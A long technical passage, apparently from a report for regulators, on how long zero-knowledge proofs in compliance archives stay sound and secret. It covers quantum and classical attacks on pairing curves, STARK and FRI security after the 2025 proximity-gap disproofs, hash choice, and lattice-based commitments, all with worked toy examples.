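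Current machines are far smaller. IBM announced a 520-qubit processor, Nighthawk r3, in November 2026, according to クラウド Watch's *IBM、520量子ビットの次世代量子プロセッサー「IBM Quantum Nighthawk r3」を発表* (2026). The smallest design in the table needs 37 times as many qubits, and Google's upper limit is about 960 times as many. IBM plans to link two of these processors into a system of more than 1,000 qubits in 2027. EconoTimes' *Starknet Cites 26-Fold Drop in Estimated Qubits Needed to Break Wallet Key* puts the largest qubit array so far at about 6,000, but holding qubits in an array is much easier than running a long computation on them.

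The gap in reliability is larger than the gap in size. IBM designed its processor to carry out 10,000 operations accurately, but the attack needs tens of millions of Toffoli gates. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 percent, or 1 in 200,000, on Quantinuum's Helios processor. Guang and colleagues estimate that an unsplit attack needs an error rate well below 1 in 57 billion for each logical qubit and Toffoli gate. The two rates may not cover the same steps, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

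### BN254 and BLS12-381

These estimates are all for secp256k1, which Groth16 cannot use because the curve has no efficient pairing. Groth16 commonly uses BN254, which Ethereum supports directly, or BLS12-381, which Zcash's Sapling uses. Babbush and colleagues did not rigorously estimate what breaking either curve would take. They expect BN254 to require only moderately more resources than secp256k1. They expect BLS12-381 to require a somewhat larger machine, but think breaking it would still be within reach of the first quantum computers able to break 256-bit curves.

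Schrottenloher's circuits allow a rougher but more concrete comparison. Arithmetic on secp256k1 takes unusually few gates because its prime lies just below a power of two. His version for any 256-bit prime, which would cover BN254, uses the same number of qubits but about 106 million Toffoli gates, compared with 73 million for secp256k1. The qubit count grows in proportion to the length of the coordinates and the gates per addition grow roughly with its square, while the number of additions stays about the same. BLS12-381, with 381-bit coordinates, would therefore need about 1,800 logical qubits and 230 million Toffoli gates.

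Much larger curves would not help for long. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking a 1,024-bit curve would take almost 5,000 logical qubits and about 64 times the running time. A regulator that moved its archive to such a curve might gain a few years.

### The security that BN254 lost in 2016

BN254 has already lost much of its margin against ordinary computers. A pairing maps points on the curve to a third group, which lies inside a finite field. An attacker can use the pairing to turn a logarithm problem on the curve into one in that field, where faster methods exist. Designers knew this, so they chose a field whose elements are 12 × 254 = 3,048 bits long, which cryptographers thought was enough for about 128 bits of security.

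In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster version of the number field sieve, the main algorithm for logarithms in such fields. Their version uses the fact that 12 factors into 3 × 4. Alfred Menezes, Palash Sarkar and Shashank Singh then estimated the security of curves like BN254 at about 110 bits, and Barbulescu and Sylvain Duquesne later put it at about 100 bits.

At 100 bits, a machine making a billion billion attempts a second would still need about 40,000 years. The loss looks worse for an archive that must last for decades. If a forger's capacity doubles every two years, as assumed earlier, 100 bits lasts 40 years instead of 96. One paper shortened the expected life of every setup on the curve by those 56 years, without anyone building a new kind of machine. An ordinary computer that completed the attack would recover the same reusable trapdoor as a quantum one.

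Zcash moved to BLS12-381 for Sapling in 2018. Many Ethereum systems still use BN254, partly because Ethereum's built-in support for it makes proofs cheap to check. Moving to BLS12-381 restores most of the lost classical security but, by the estimate above, only roughly doubles the number of gates in a quantum attack.

### What stays secret in old proofs

An attacker who holds every secret number in a Groth16 setup still learns nothing about the private data from an honest proof. The prover hides that data by adding random multiples of δ:

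a = α + U(τ) + rδ and b = β + V(τ) + sδ,

with new random numbers r and s for each proof. Take the earlier example modulo 101, where α = 7 and δ = 5, and suppose the attacker has worked out that a = 10. If the private data gave U(τ) = 20, then r was 37. If it gave U(τ) = 60, then r was 29. The prover was equally likely to pick either, so the value 10 is no evidence for one set of data over the other. The same holds for b, and the verifier's equation then fixes c. Cryptographers call this perfect zero knowledge, because no amount of computing power weakens it.

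The private data therefore stays safe even when the proof, if nothing independent dates it to before the break, has become worthless as evidence.

Perfect secrecy requires r and s to be truly random. If the prover's software used a predictable generator, an attacker who knows the trapdoor could subtract the hiding terms and test guesses about the data. The guarantee covers only the proof, not the files stored beside it. Babbush and colleagues explain that Zcash encrypts its transaction notes with keys from an elliptic-curve key exchange, so a quantum attacker who knows a user's address could read the amounts and messages. A regulator that stores witnesses under similar encryption has the same problem.

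### Why general proofs cannot keep both properties forever

A better design could not make soundness permanent as well, unless most complexity theorists are wrong about a basic conjecture. The limit applies to NP-complete statements, such as "this circuit has a witness". A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it.

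According to the theorem, no proof system for NP-complete statements can have both unconditional soundness and statistical zero knowledge unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Statistical zero knowledge, which is slightly weaker than perfect zero knowledge, means that even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns at most a negligible amount. The polynomial hierarchy is an infinite sequence of problem classes. Problems in NP involve deciding whether some x has an easily checked property. Problems at the next level involve deciding whether there is an x such that every y has such a property, and each higher level adds another alternation between "some" and "every". The hierarchy collapses if, above some level, the extra alternations add no new problems. Few theorists believe that it does, but nobody has ruled it out.

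Lance Fortnow published the main step of the argument in 1987. If someone runs the simulator on a false statement, it still produces conversations, because it doesn't need a witness. If the verifier would reject them, they differ visibly from conversations about true statements. If the verifier would accept them, the challenges can't be properly random, because otherwise a cheating prover could imitate the simulator and convince a real verifier. Either way, an all-powerful helper could use the difference to convince a checker, in a short conversation, that no witness exists. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed the same year that if such conversations existed for NP-complete problems, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

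The theorem concerns systems that can handle any NP statement. Some particular problems, such as whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points, have proofs with both properties. A rule with enough special structure might allow such a proof, but the regulator would need a new design for each rule.

Another way is to give the prover and the verifier separate, related secrets. Rafael Pass and Abhi Shelat showed in 2005 that the limit also holds for one-message proofs with public parameters, the kind a regulator would file. But they also showed that both properties are possible for all of NP if a trusted dealer hands out such secrets. With such secrets, the regulator would have to keep its own from every operator for 300 years, and an outsider would have no reason to trust the result.

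A proof given by several provers who cannot communicate can also have both properties. Suppose two provers agree in advance on a random string w. The verifier sends the first prover a random 128-bit string r. To commit to the bit 0, that prover answers w, and to commit to 1, they answer w XOR r, which flips the bits of w wherever r has a 1. The answer looks random, so it reveals nothing about the committed bit. Later the second prover, who has never seen r, opens the commitment by revealing w. To change the committed bit, the second prover would have to guess r, which has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success. The security does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson showed in 1988 that two separated provers can prove any NP statement in a similar way.

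In 2021 Pouriya Alikhani and colleagues carried out such a proof in a laboratory with provers 60 metres apart. The provers had to answer before light could travel between them, so they couldn't consult each other. This gave the verifiers who were present good reason to be convinced. But someone who reads the transcript a century later can't tell whether the provers were apart, and has to trust the verifiers' account, much as with a setup ceremony.

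A regulator that wants filed proofs of general rules must therefore usually choose which property should be permanent. Litecoin, a cryptocurrency, allows for this choice in its private transactions, which hide amounts in commitments. The current commitments keep the amounts secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but an attacker with a quantum computer could open them to false amounts and create coins. According to Babbush and colleagues, the design includes an option to switch to a different kind of commitment, which would protect the money supply but let a quantum attacker read the amounts.

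For most compliance archives, permanent secrecy seems a better choice than unconditional soundness, which short proofs can't have anyway. A regulator can renew evidence before an assumption fails, but it can't make private data secret again after someone has read it.

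## Hash-based proofs and the disproof of the proximity-gap conjecture

Hash-based proofs have no trapdoor for a quantum computer to recover. The best-known design is the STARK, short for "scalable transparent argument of knowledge", which replaces elliptic curves with a hash function and random spot checks. More checks make a proof harder to forge but also longer. For years many designers relied on a conjecture from coding theory to choose the number of checks, and mathematicians disproved it in November 2025.

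### Turning a computation into a list

A STARK prover records the computation in a table with one row per step. Suppose a rule requires each number to be the square of the one before, modulo 17, and the operator's table contains 3, 9, 13 and 16. The prover labels the rows with successive powers of 4, which are 1, 4, 16 and 13 modulo 17. Only one polynomial of degree below 4 takes the right value at each label:

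T(x) = 6 + 13x + 2x² + 16x³.

Moving down a row multiplies the label by 4, so the rule becomes T(4x) = T(x)² for x = 1, 4 and 16. As in Groth16, the check comes down to a division. The rule holds in all three places exactly when

T(4x) − T(x)² = Q(x) · (x − 1)(x − 4)(x − 16)

for some polynomial Q, which here also has degree below 4.

The prover then computes T at many more points than the table has rows. In the example, these could be all 16 nonzero numbers modulo 17, which gives a list of values four times as long as the table. Coding theorists call this list a Reed–Solomon codeword, and they call the ratio of the table's length to the list's length, here 1/4, its rate, ρ. The prover commits to the list by publishing its Merkle root, and can then reveal any single value with a short path of hashes.

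The extra values make errors easy to find. If the operator had broken the rule in one row, the division would leave a remainder. The verifier can compute each quotient from two values of T, and these quotients would match any polynomial of degree below 4 in at most 6 of the 16 places. (Real systems choose points where the divisor isn't zero.) With a million rows and the same rule and rate, one bad row would still spoil at least half of the quotients. The verifier therefore only needs to check whether the lists for T and Q are close to low-degree polynomials, but it has to do so without reading either list in full.

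### Folding the list in half

FRI, a test that Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues published in 2018, does this by repeatedly halving the list. As Veridise's *Proximity Gap and Correlated Agreement* explains, any polynomial splits into its even and odd powers:

T(x) = E(x²) + x · O(x²).

In the example, E(y) = 6 + 2y and O(y) = 13 + 16y. The verifier sends a random number r, and the prover replaces T with E + rO. The new polynomial has half as many coefficients and needs half as many points, because x and −x have the same square. With r = 5, the new polynomial is 3 + 14y, evaluated at the 8 squares modulo 17. The verifier then sends a second random number, r = 3, and the prover folds 3 + 14y into the constant 11.

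The prover commits to each shorter list before learning the next challenge. The verifier then checks the folds at random places. Suppose it picks x = 2 and opens T(2) = 15 and T(−2) = 13. Modulo 17, these give E(4) = (15 + 13)/2 = 14 and O(4) = (15 − 13)/4 = 9, so the folded value at 4 should be 14 + 5 × 9 = 59, or 8. The second list contains 8 at that place, since 3 + 14 × 4 is also 59. The verifier follows the same place through the next fold and compares the result with the constant. A table with a million rows takes about 20 folds.

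In a filed proof, the Fiat-Shamir step replaces the verifier, so the challenges and the places to check come from hashes of the Merkle roots.

### How many queries give 128 bits

Cryptographers call each spot check a query. The proximity parameter, δ, is the fraction of a list that has to be wrong before the test can be relied on to reject it. One random query misses the errors in such a list with a probability of at most about 1 − δ, so t queries all miss them with a probability of about (1 − δ)ᵗ. Reaching 128 bits takes

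t = 128 / log₂(1/(1 − δ)).

A larger δ means fewer queries, but δ cannot exceed 1 − ρ, a limit called capacity. In the example, some polynomial of degree below 4 passes through any four values, so no list of 16 can be wrong in more than 12 places. Below capacity, the number of queries depends on how much mathematicians can prove.

| Limit at rate 1/4 | δ | Bits per query | Queries for 128 bits | Status |
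|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, 1 − ρ | 3/4 | 2 | 64 | Conjectured, now disproved |
| Johnson bound, 1 − √ρ | 1/2 | 1 | 128 | Proved for any δ below it |
| Unique decoding, (1 − ρ)/2 | 3/8 | 0.68 | 189 | Proved |

At most one low-degree polynomial can be within the unique-decoding limit of a list. In the example, the limit is 6 errors. Two polynomials that each differ from the list in at most 6 places would agree with each other in at least 4, so they must be the same polynomial. At distances between that limit and the Johnson bound, a few low-degree polynomials may be close enough to the list, but theorems still limit how many.

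Queries account for most of a proof's size. For a list of four million values, each query needs a Merkle path of 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, in the first tree alone. That comes to 45 kilobytes for 64 queries and 133 kilobytes for 189.

The query count leaves out several other ways to cheat. A forger may get a lucky folding challenge, which turns a bad list into a good one. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* puts the chance of this at about n/|F|, where n is the size of the statement and |F| is the number of values that a challenge can take. For a billion-step computation with 128-bit challenges, this limits security to about 98 bits, however many queries the verifier makes. A forger may also find a collision in the hash function or exploit a weakness in the Fiat-Shamir step.

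Designers can also make each forgery attempt take more computation by "grinding". The prover has to find a number whose hash begins with, say, 20 zero bits before learning where the queries fall. An honest prover does this once, with about a million hashes, but a forger has to repeat it for every attempt, so grinding adds 20 bits of security to the query phase.

### What the conjecture said

Queries catch a prover who folds incorrectly, but not one who starts with a bad list, folds it correctly and hopes that a random r makes the result look good. The security proof therefore has to show that few values of r would do this.

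For a given E and O, the lists E + rO form a line, with one list for each r. A proximity gap means that either very few of these lists are close to a low-degree polynomial or all of them are. Researchers usually prove a stronger property called correlated agreement, which means that if enough lists on the line are close, then E and O must each be close to a low-degree polynomial, with their errors in the same places. The original list must then also have been close, so a list that starts far from every low-degree polynomial almost always stays far when E and O are combined.

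Ben-Sasson, Dan Carmon, Yuval Ishai, Swastik Kopparty and Shubhangi Saraf proved this for every δ below the Johnson bound and conjectured that it holds up to capacity. Many teams relied on the conjecture because it halves the number of queries. kkrt-labs' *ZK-VM Benchmarks* gives the usual formula for bits of security: the number of queries, times the base-2 logarithm of how many times longer the list is than the table, plus the grinding bits.

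### The disproofs of November 2025

Six papers on the subject appeared within a week in November 2025, and zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* identifies three that disprove the conjecture. Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen studied how far random lists lie from low-degree polynomials. A counting argument shows why that matters near capacity. Suppose a list has n random values, each drawn from q possibilities. To match a polynomial of degree below k on a particular set of a points, the list needs a − k coincidences, because the first k points fix the polynomial. The probability of this is q^−(a−k). When a is only slightly larger than k, there are so many ways to choose a points out of n that they outweigh this tiny probability, and a typical random list has many polynomials nearby.

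At rate 1/4 with 128-bit values, the two effects balance when a is about 25.6 percent of n, compared with 25 percent at capacity. The largest δ that could still be safe falls from 0.75 to about 0.744, and 128 bits of security requires 66 queries instead of 64. This is consistent with zkSecurity's estimate that moving to the nearest parameters not yet ruled out makes proofs up to 2–3 percent larger.

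*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved the correlated-agreement conjecture and two related conjectures that supported DEEP-FRI and WHIR, later variants of the test. Crites and Stewart proposed weaker versions that stop at the limit set by the counting argument. They also proved that correlated agreement with a small enough error would imply new results in list decoding, a problem about recovering messages from noisy signals. Proving the replacement conjecture will therefore require progress on a problem that coding theorists have studied for decades.

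The third disproof came from Ben-Sasson, Carmon, Kopparty and Saraf, four of the five people who had made the conjecture, together with Ulrich Haböck. They found that for some codes the number of lucky challenges jumps to nearly n² at the Johnson bound. Below the bound, they found that it grows only in proportion to n, whereas the earlier theorem allowed n². For a list of four million values, this recovers roughly 22 bits in the folding step.

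Rohan Goyal and Venkatesan Guruswami proved that proximity gaps extend beyond the Johnson bound for Reed–Solomon codes with randomly chosen points. FRI can't simply adopt random points, because its folding needs points that pair up by having the same square. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) reviews what remains unsolved, and the Ethereum Foundation has offered a $1 million Proximity Prize for answers.

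### How many bits the deployed systems lost

The attacks implied by the counterexamples reduce security only a little. A proof with 64 queries at rate 1/4 drops from 128 bits of security to about 126. Giacomo Fenzi and Antonio Sanso, who work on these attacks, discussed on the podcast Zero Knowledge how the new results slightly degrade conjectured security.

The loss is much larger if only proved security counts. At the Johnson bound, the same 64 queries give 64 bits. Pico, a system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly, uses 84 queries at rate 1/2 and 16 bits of grinding. The conjectured formula gives it 100 bits. At the Johnson bound, each query adds only half a bit, so the total including grinding is 58 bits, and further losses reduce the proved figure to 53. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, writes more loosely that each time a conjecture falls, 100 advertised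 bits "might actually be 80".

These numbers matter more to an archive than to a payment system, which can switch to more queries for future proofs. A filed proof contains a fixed number of answers, and nobody can add to them without the witness. The regulator's safest course is to require enough queries for the unique-decoding limit from the start, which makes proofs up to three times as long. It could instead have operators use longer lists. At rate 1/16, each query provides 2 bits of security at the Johnson bound, so 64 queries are again enough, but the prover has to encode and hash four times as much data.

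A STARK that loses some bits of security is still safer than a Groth16 proof whose trapdoor has leaked. A STARK has no secret to recover and reuse, so a forger has to do the computation for each forgery separately.

### The Ethereum Foundation's targets for provable security

Ethereum plans to let its computers check a short proof of each block instead of repeating the transactions. The proofs come from zkVMs, which are proof systems for ordinary programs, or from zkEVMs if the programs are Ethereum's own. In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025) asked for 128 bits of security but said it would accept 100 in the first months. In December, after the disproofs, Kadianakis announced that only provable bits of security would count toward the target.

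To measure them, the Foundation built a calculator called soundcalc. It works out the security of each round of a proof and takes the lowest figure, because a forger would attack the weakest round. In December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation's *soundcalc* page still gave OpenVM and ZisK, two leading zkVMs, as examples of systems that might move from a heuristic to provable parameters. The Foundation then set three milestones:

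- **End of February 2026:** teams connect their systems to soundcalc.
- **End of May 2026:** 100 provable bits and a final proof of at most 600 KiB.
- **End of 2026:** 128 provable bits, a final proof of at most 300 KiB and a formal argument that the system's parts fit together soundly.

*zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) later moved the last deadline to early December. The size limits make the required bits of security harder to reach, because without them a team could just add queries.

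A soundcalc report on a test version of OpenVM's next release, *OpenVM2 (v2.0.0-beta)*, apparently from the spring of 2026, sets its result beside those of five other systems:

| System | Provable bits | Final proof |
|---|---|---|
| Pico | 53 | 281 KiB |
| Airbender | 64 | 1,951 KiB |
| SP1 | 98 | 1,001 KiB |
| OpenVM 1.5 | 100 | 8,231 KiB |
| OpenVM 2.0 beta | 100 | 140 KiB |
| ZisK | 128 | 313 KiB |

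On these figures, only ZisK and the OpenVM beta met the May targets. None of the six met the December targets, although ZisK's proof was only 13 KiB too large. It is unclear whether any team met them by the deadline. The Ethereum Foundation's *Track Progress* page, last updated on 2 November, listed soundcalc integration as a criterion for zkVMs but had not yet marked it as active.

OpenVM provides a strong guarantee without a huge final proof. The first proof in its new version takes up about 24 megabytes. OpenVM then uses a technique called recursion, adding three layers that each prove that the verifier would accept the proofs below. The last layer uses lists 16 times as long as its tables to keep the number of queries down. The final proof is about 170 times smaller than the first.

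Researchers are also trying to raise the provable security figures without changing the systems. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) introduced a public contest in August. Participants use AI agents to work on one proximity problem, aiming to prove 128 bits, and the proof checker Lean verifies each improvement. A regulator could rely on such a bound permanently, but it would cover only the part of the system it describes.

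According to 品傳媒's *以太坊leanVM完成形式化驗證 後量子轉型目標提前至2028年底* (2026), the Foundation researcher Justin Drake announced in November that leanVM, a small zkVM for combining signatures, had passed end-to-end formal verification. This shows that the code matches its specification, but not that the hash function is secure.

### Hash functions built for circuits

Recursion requires the prover to compute many hashes inside a circuit, which is inefficient with ordinary hash functions. SHA-256 and Keccak manipulate individual bits, so a circuit that only adds and multiplies large numbers needs tens of thousands of equations to compute one SHA-256 hash. Algebraic hash functions such as Poseidon use addition and multiplication modulo a prime, so they need only a few hundred equations per hash.

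The same simplicity may help an attacker. A common version of Poseidon raises numbers to the fifth power in each of its 65 rounds, so its output is a polynomial in the input of degree up to about 5⁶⁵, or 2¹⁵¹. Finding an input for a given output means solving that polynomial, which is infeasible by direct methods. With 8 rounds, the degree would be only about 390,000 and the polynomial would be easy to solve. Attackers therefore look for ways to skip rounds or to solve large polynomials faster.

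In 2025 Sanso and Giuseppe Vitto used a faster root-finding method to break several shortened versions of Poseidon that the Ethereum Foundation had set as prize problems. They did not break the full function. But cryptographers have studied algebraic hashes such as Poseidon for far less time than Keccak or SHA-256, so an attack on a shortened version is a stronger warning than it would be for an older hash.

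Danga (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*, reports that on 24 November 2026 Ethereum Foundation researchers recommended Keccak-256 for Ethereum's planned move to hash-based cryptography. They compared it with Poseidon, BLAKE2, BLAKE3 and SHA2-256, and wanted the function with the largest public body of analysis and a wide safety margin. BLAKE3 is faster to prove, but they rejected it because it has few rounds and few people have tried to attack it. The researchers no longer had to choose for speed, because leanVM can prove more than 500,000 runs of Keccak's core function per second on their target hardware.

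An archive has even more reason than a blockchain to prefer the older function. If someone breaks Poseidon, a forger can change values after committing to them, and neither the number of queries nor the proximity theorems protect the proof. The OpenVM 2.0 software includes configurations that use Poseidon2, a newer version of Poseidon. OpenVM's 100 bits of provable security do not measure the strength of that hash, because *soundcalc* measures the interactive proof underneath.

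### A circuit that predicts its own challenge

The Fiat-Shamir step also depends on how the hash function behaves. *How to Prove False Statements*, the 2025 paper on forged GKR proofs, describes an attack that works because anyone can compute the supposedly random challenge, and so can the circuit itself.

GKR checks a computation layer by layer, starting from its outputs. Suppose a circuit has two outputs, and a forger wants to prove that both are 0. The verifier draws a line that takes the first output's value at 0 and the second's at 1, then tests the line at a random point r. If the claim is true, the line is 0 everywhere. The forger builds a circuit that computes the Fiat-Shamir hash internally, predicts r and outputs r and r − 1. Its line takes the value

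r(1 − r) + (r − 1)r = 0

at exactly the point that the verifier tests. If r is 5, the real outputs are 5 and 4, but the proof that both are 0 passes. The trick works for any choice of hash function, so switching from Poseidon to Keccak doesn't remove it.

The paper also shows how to turn any circuit into one that gives the same output for every input but allows proofs of a false output. A regulator therefore can't detect this by testing an operator's circuit on sample data, and would have to examine how the circuit computes its answers. Choosing the hash function only after the circuit is fixed blocks the simplest form of the attack, though the paper describes other forms that are less practical or need further assumptions.

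The attack concerns GKR and doesn't forge proofs in a plain STARK with FRI, but the two methods are now used together. zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026) describes how OpenVM uses GKR to check that its tables agree. The attack does not obviously carry over, because GKR there only adds up fractions and leaves no room for a hidden hash function. But recursive circuits normally compute Fiat-Shamir hashes, so banning the hash from the circuit would also ban recursion.

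### What quantum search costs

Shor's algorithm relies on a repeating pattern, which a good hash function doesn't have. A quantum attacker can still use Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities in about √N steps. With it, finding an input for a given 256-bit hash takes about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. The best known quantum method for finding collisions takes about 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, but it also needs about 2⁸⁵ entries of quantum-accessible memory, so few cryptographers consider it a practical threat. A 384-bit hash would restore 128-bit collision security even against that method.

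Forging a filed proof means searching for a commitment whose hash picks places where the errors don't show. Grover's algorithm speeds up this kind of search on a quantum computer, so a proof with 128 bits of security against ordinary computers may have only about 64 against a quantum attacker, and one with 100 bits may have only 50. According to the soundcalc page, its figures do not carry over directly to quantum attackers.

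Each quantum step is slow and the steps must run in sequence, which makes these smaller numbers less alarming. A machine that could run the search at a million steps a second would need more than 500,000 years for 2⁶⁴ steps and about 36 years for 2⁵⁰. A thousand such machines would finish about 32 times faster, reducing the 36 years to roughly one. Even a million steps a second is very optimistic, because the machine in Google's estimate would perform about 75,000 Toffoli gates a second, and one hash takes tens of thousands of them.

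The regulator can avoid the problem by doubling the security target to 256 bits, though pairing-based proofs have no comparable remedy. At rate 1/4, reaching 256 bits requires 256 queries at the Johnson bound or 378 at the unique-decoding radius, along with larger challenges and a longer hash. Proofs roughly double in length, which is a modest increase for an archive.

### Are these proofs "just based on hashes"?

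a16z crypto disputes supporters' frequent claim that hash-based proofs are the conservative choice because they are "just based on hashes". It points out that most deployed systems use algebraic hashes, many have relied on conjectured proximity bounds, many aim for fewer than 128 bits of security, and some do all three. The firm invests in the field and made the argument while releasing a lattice-based rival, but the soundcalc results and the Foundation's change of hash function support much of the criticism.

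The security of a hash-based proof can rest on the hash function alone if the proof uses a well-studied hash such as Keccak, enough queries for a proved bound, and challenges large enough to make the chance of a lucky fold negligible. The hash must do more than resist collisions, since the Fiat-Shamir step also needs it to behave like a random function. OpenVM 2.0 uses enough queries for a proved bound, but it falls short of 128 bits of security, and its hash, Poseidon2, is not well studied enough.

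The disproof also didn't affect proofs with conservative parameters, meaning those inside the unique-decoding limit. If a regulator had filed such a proof in 2020, it would have the same guarantee today. The disproof reduced security only for proofs whose designers had relied on unproven assumptions to halve the file size.

### Proof sizes and pairing-based wrappers

OpenVM's 140 KiB proof is about 1,100 times as long as a 128-byte Groth16 proof, and ZisK's is about 2,500 times as long. The extra length is expensive on a blockchain, where thousands of computers store and check every proof, but it hardly matters to the regulator. A day's 110,000 proofs would take up about 16 gigabytes at OpenVM's size and 14 megabytes at Groth16's, and either archive would fit on a cheap memory card.

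Blockchain projects often avoid the expense by wrapping the STARK in a second proof. They use a pairing-based system to prove that they know a STARK the verifier accepts, and publish only the second proof. Succinct, which makes SP1, planned to wrap its STARKs in Groth16 proofs to make them cheap to use on Ethereum. zkSecurity's audit of OpenVM 2.0 describes a similar component that compresses the final STARK into a small Plonk proof with KZG commitments.

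The wrapper brings back the assumption that the STARK avoided. Anyone who holds the outer system's trapdoor can forge a proof that they know an accepted STARK without having one, and the STARK's queries and hashes do nothing to prevent this. If the wrapper uses BN254, the whole proof has at most about 100 bits of security against ordinary computers, even if the STARK inside has 128, and a large quantum computer would break it. The Foundation's 2025 rules for real-time proofs therefore forbid wrappers that use trusted setups.

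On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation urged people to withdraw their money from Tornado Cash, a privacy application that combines Groth16 with an algebraic hash. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the Foundation warned that today's computers could already attack a cryptographic system used by such applications, but said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe.

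An operator that wants short proofs for daily use can still make wrappers if it also files the STARK that each one contains. The regulator can then ignore the wrapper and check the STARK directly. Before storing the STARK, the regulator should confirm that it is zero-knowledge on its own, because if only the wrapper hides the witness, the STARK could expose private data.

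## Lattice-based proofs and the attacks found in 2026

Lattice-based proofs could have shorter files than hash-based proofs, without needing pairings or a trusted setup. In 2026 they became fast enough to prove ordinary programs. That autumn, AI models found new algorithms for the problems these proofs rely on. None threatens a system in use, but they weaken the usual plan for making a lattice scheme last, which is to enlarge its parameters.

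### Short solutions and Ajtai commitments

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Adding or subtracting any two of its points gives another point in the grid. The hard problem is to find a point close to the origin, other than the origin itself. This is easy to solve on paper in two dimensions, but the work required by the best practical methods grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

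Proof systems use a version called the short integer solution problem, or SIS. Given a public table A of random numbers modulo some number q, the task is to find a list z of small whole numbers, not all zero, such that Az = 0 (modulo q). Each entry of Az comes from multiplying one row of A by z, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The whole-number solutions of any size form a lattice, because the sum of two solutions is also a solution.

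In an Ajtai commitment, named after the computer scientist Miklós Ajtai, the prover commits to a list s of small numbers by publishing t = As modulo q. Suppose q is 101 and A has the rows (23, 57, 88, 41) and (64, 12, 35, 90). To commit to s = (1, 0, 1, 1), the prover adds the first, third and fourth numbers in each row, which gives 152 and 189. Modulo 101 these are 51 and 88, so the commitment is (51, 88).

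Anyone can use ordinary algebra to find another list with the same commitment, such as (43, 81, 0, 0), but the verifier rejects it because its entries are too large. A cheat would need two different short lists with the same commitment, and the difference between them would be a short solution to SIS. Such solutions exist in larger tables. With 14 columns there are 16,384 lists of zeros and ones but only 10,201 possible commitments, so some lists must share a commitment. Security depends on nobody finding these solutions when the table has hundreds of rows or more.

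A commitment to guessable data also needs added randomness. In November 2026 the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of an unpublished paper to show that he knew it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts how Michael DeBono recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible ones. In an Ajtai commitment, the prover can prevent this by adding random entries to s. If the table above had 40 extra columns for random zeros and ones, about 100 million combinations of those entries would produce each commitment, whatever the data. The commitment would then reveal almost nothing about the data, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

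Encryption uses a related problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Ngo's *A quasi-poly. time quantum algorithm for EDCP over power-of-two moduli* gives a small example modulo 11. The task is to find s₁ and s₂, given that 5s₁ + 2s₂, s₁ − 3s₂ and 4s₁ + 7s₂ are close to 6, 4 and 6, respectively. The answer is s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 3, which gives exact values of 5, 4 and 7. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would solve such equations at any size.

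### Tables made from a single column

Large random tables are slow to use, so most practical schemes build theirs from blocks in which the first column determines the rest. To get each new column, move the numbers in the previous one down one place and bring the last number to the top with its sign changed. If the first column of a 4 × 4 block is (5, 2, 7, 1), the next is (−1, 5, 2, 7), then (−7, −1, 5, 2), then (−2, −7, −1, 5).

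Multiplying by such a block is the same as multiplying two polynomials and replacing Xⁿ with −1, where n is the size of the block. If n is a power of two, mathematicians call this number system a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n. The rank, k, is the number of blocks down the table. ML-KEM, the US standard for agreeing on encryption keys, uses n = 256 and a rank of 2, 3 or 4. In ML-KEM, 256 numbers determine all 65,536 entries of a block, and computers can multiply by the block quickly.

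In *Worst-case to average-case reductions for module lattices*, Langlois and Stehlé defined the versions of SIS and LWE that use such blocks, now called Module-SIS and Module-LWE. They also described what a designer may lose by adding structure. Random cases of plain SIS and LWE are at least as hard as the worst cases of standard problems on arbitrary lattices. When the table is only one block high, the known guarantee covers only the worst cases of a special class of lattices, and an attacker might find a method that works only on that class.

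### How LaBRADOR folds a witness

Unlike Merkle roots, Ajtai commitments are additive: As₁ + As₂ = A(s₁ + s₂). This lets a prover combine many commitments into one.

Suppose the prover has committed to s₁ = (1, 0, 1, 1) with (51, 88) and to s₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) with (44, 47). The verifier sends a small random number, 3. The prover answers with z = s₁ + 3s₂ = (1, 3, 4, 1). The verifier computes Az, which is (82, 27), and compares it with (51, 88) + 3 × (44, 47), which is also (82, 27) modulo 101. The prover has sent four numbers instead of eight. With a thousand lists, the prover would still send only one list, though its entries would be larger.

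*Lattice SNARKs* (Wong and Raikos, 2025) explains LaBRADOR, a proof system that repeats this step. The prover expresses the circuit as claims about dot products, which are sums of the products of matching entries in two short lists. It then commits to the lists, folds them into one, and supplies the extra products needed to check the claims on the folded list. Sending all of this would still take a lot of space, so the prover treats the answer as a new, smaller witness and proves in another round that it would pass the check. After several rounds, the prover has little left to send.

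Folding also makes the entries grow, from at most 1 to 4 in the example. SIS gets easier to solve when the verifier must accept larger entries, so LaBRADOR's prover splits large entries into digits between rounds. In base 3, for instance, 4 becomes the digits 1 and 1.

Greyhound uses LaBRADOR to commit to polynomials, which is what KZG does for Plonk. It arranges the coefficients in a grid, so a million of them fill 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Evaluating the polynomial at a point then reduces to dot products, which LaBRADOR can prove. Neither system needs a ceremony, because anyone can generate the table A by hashing a public phrase.

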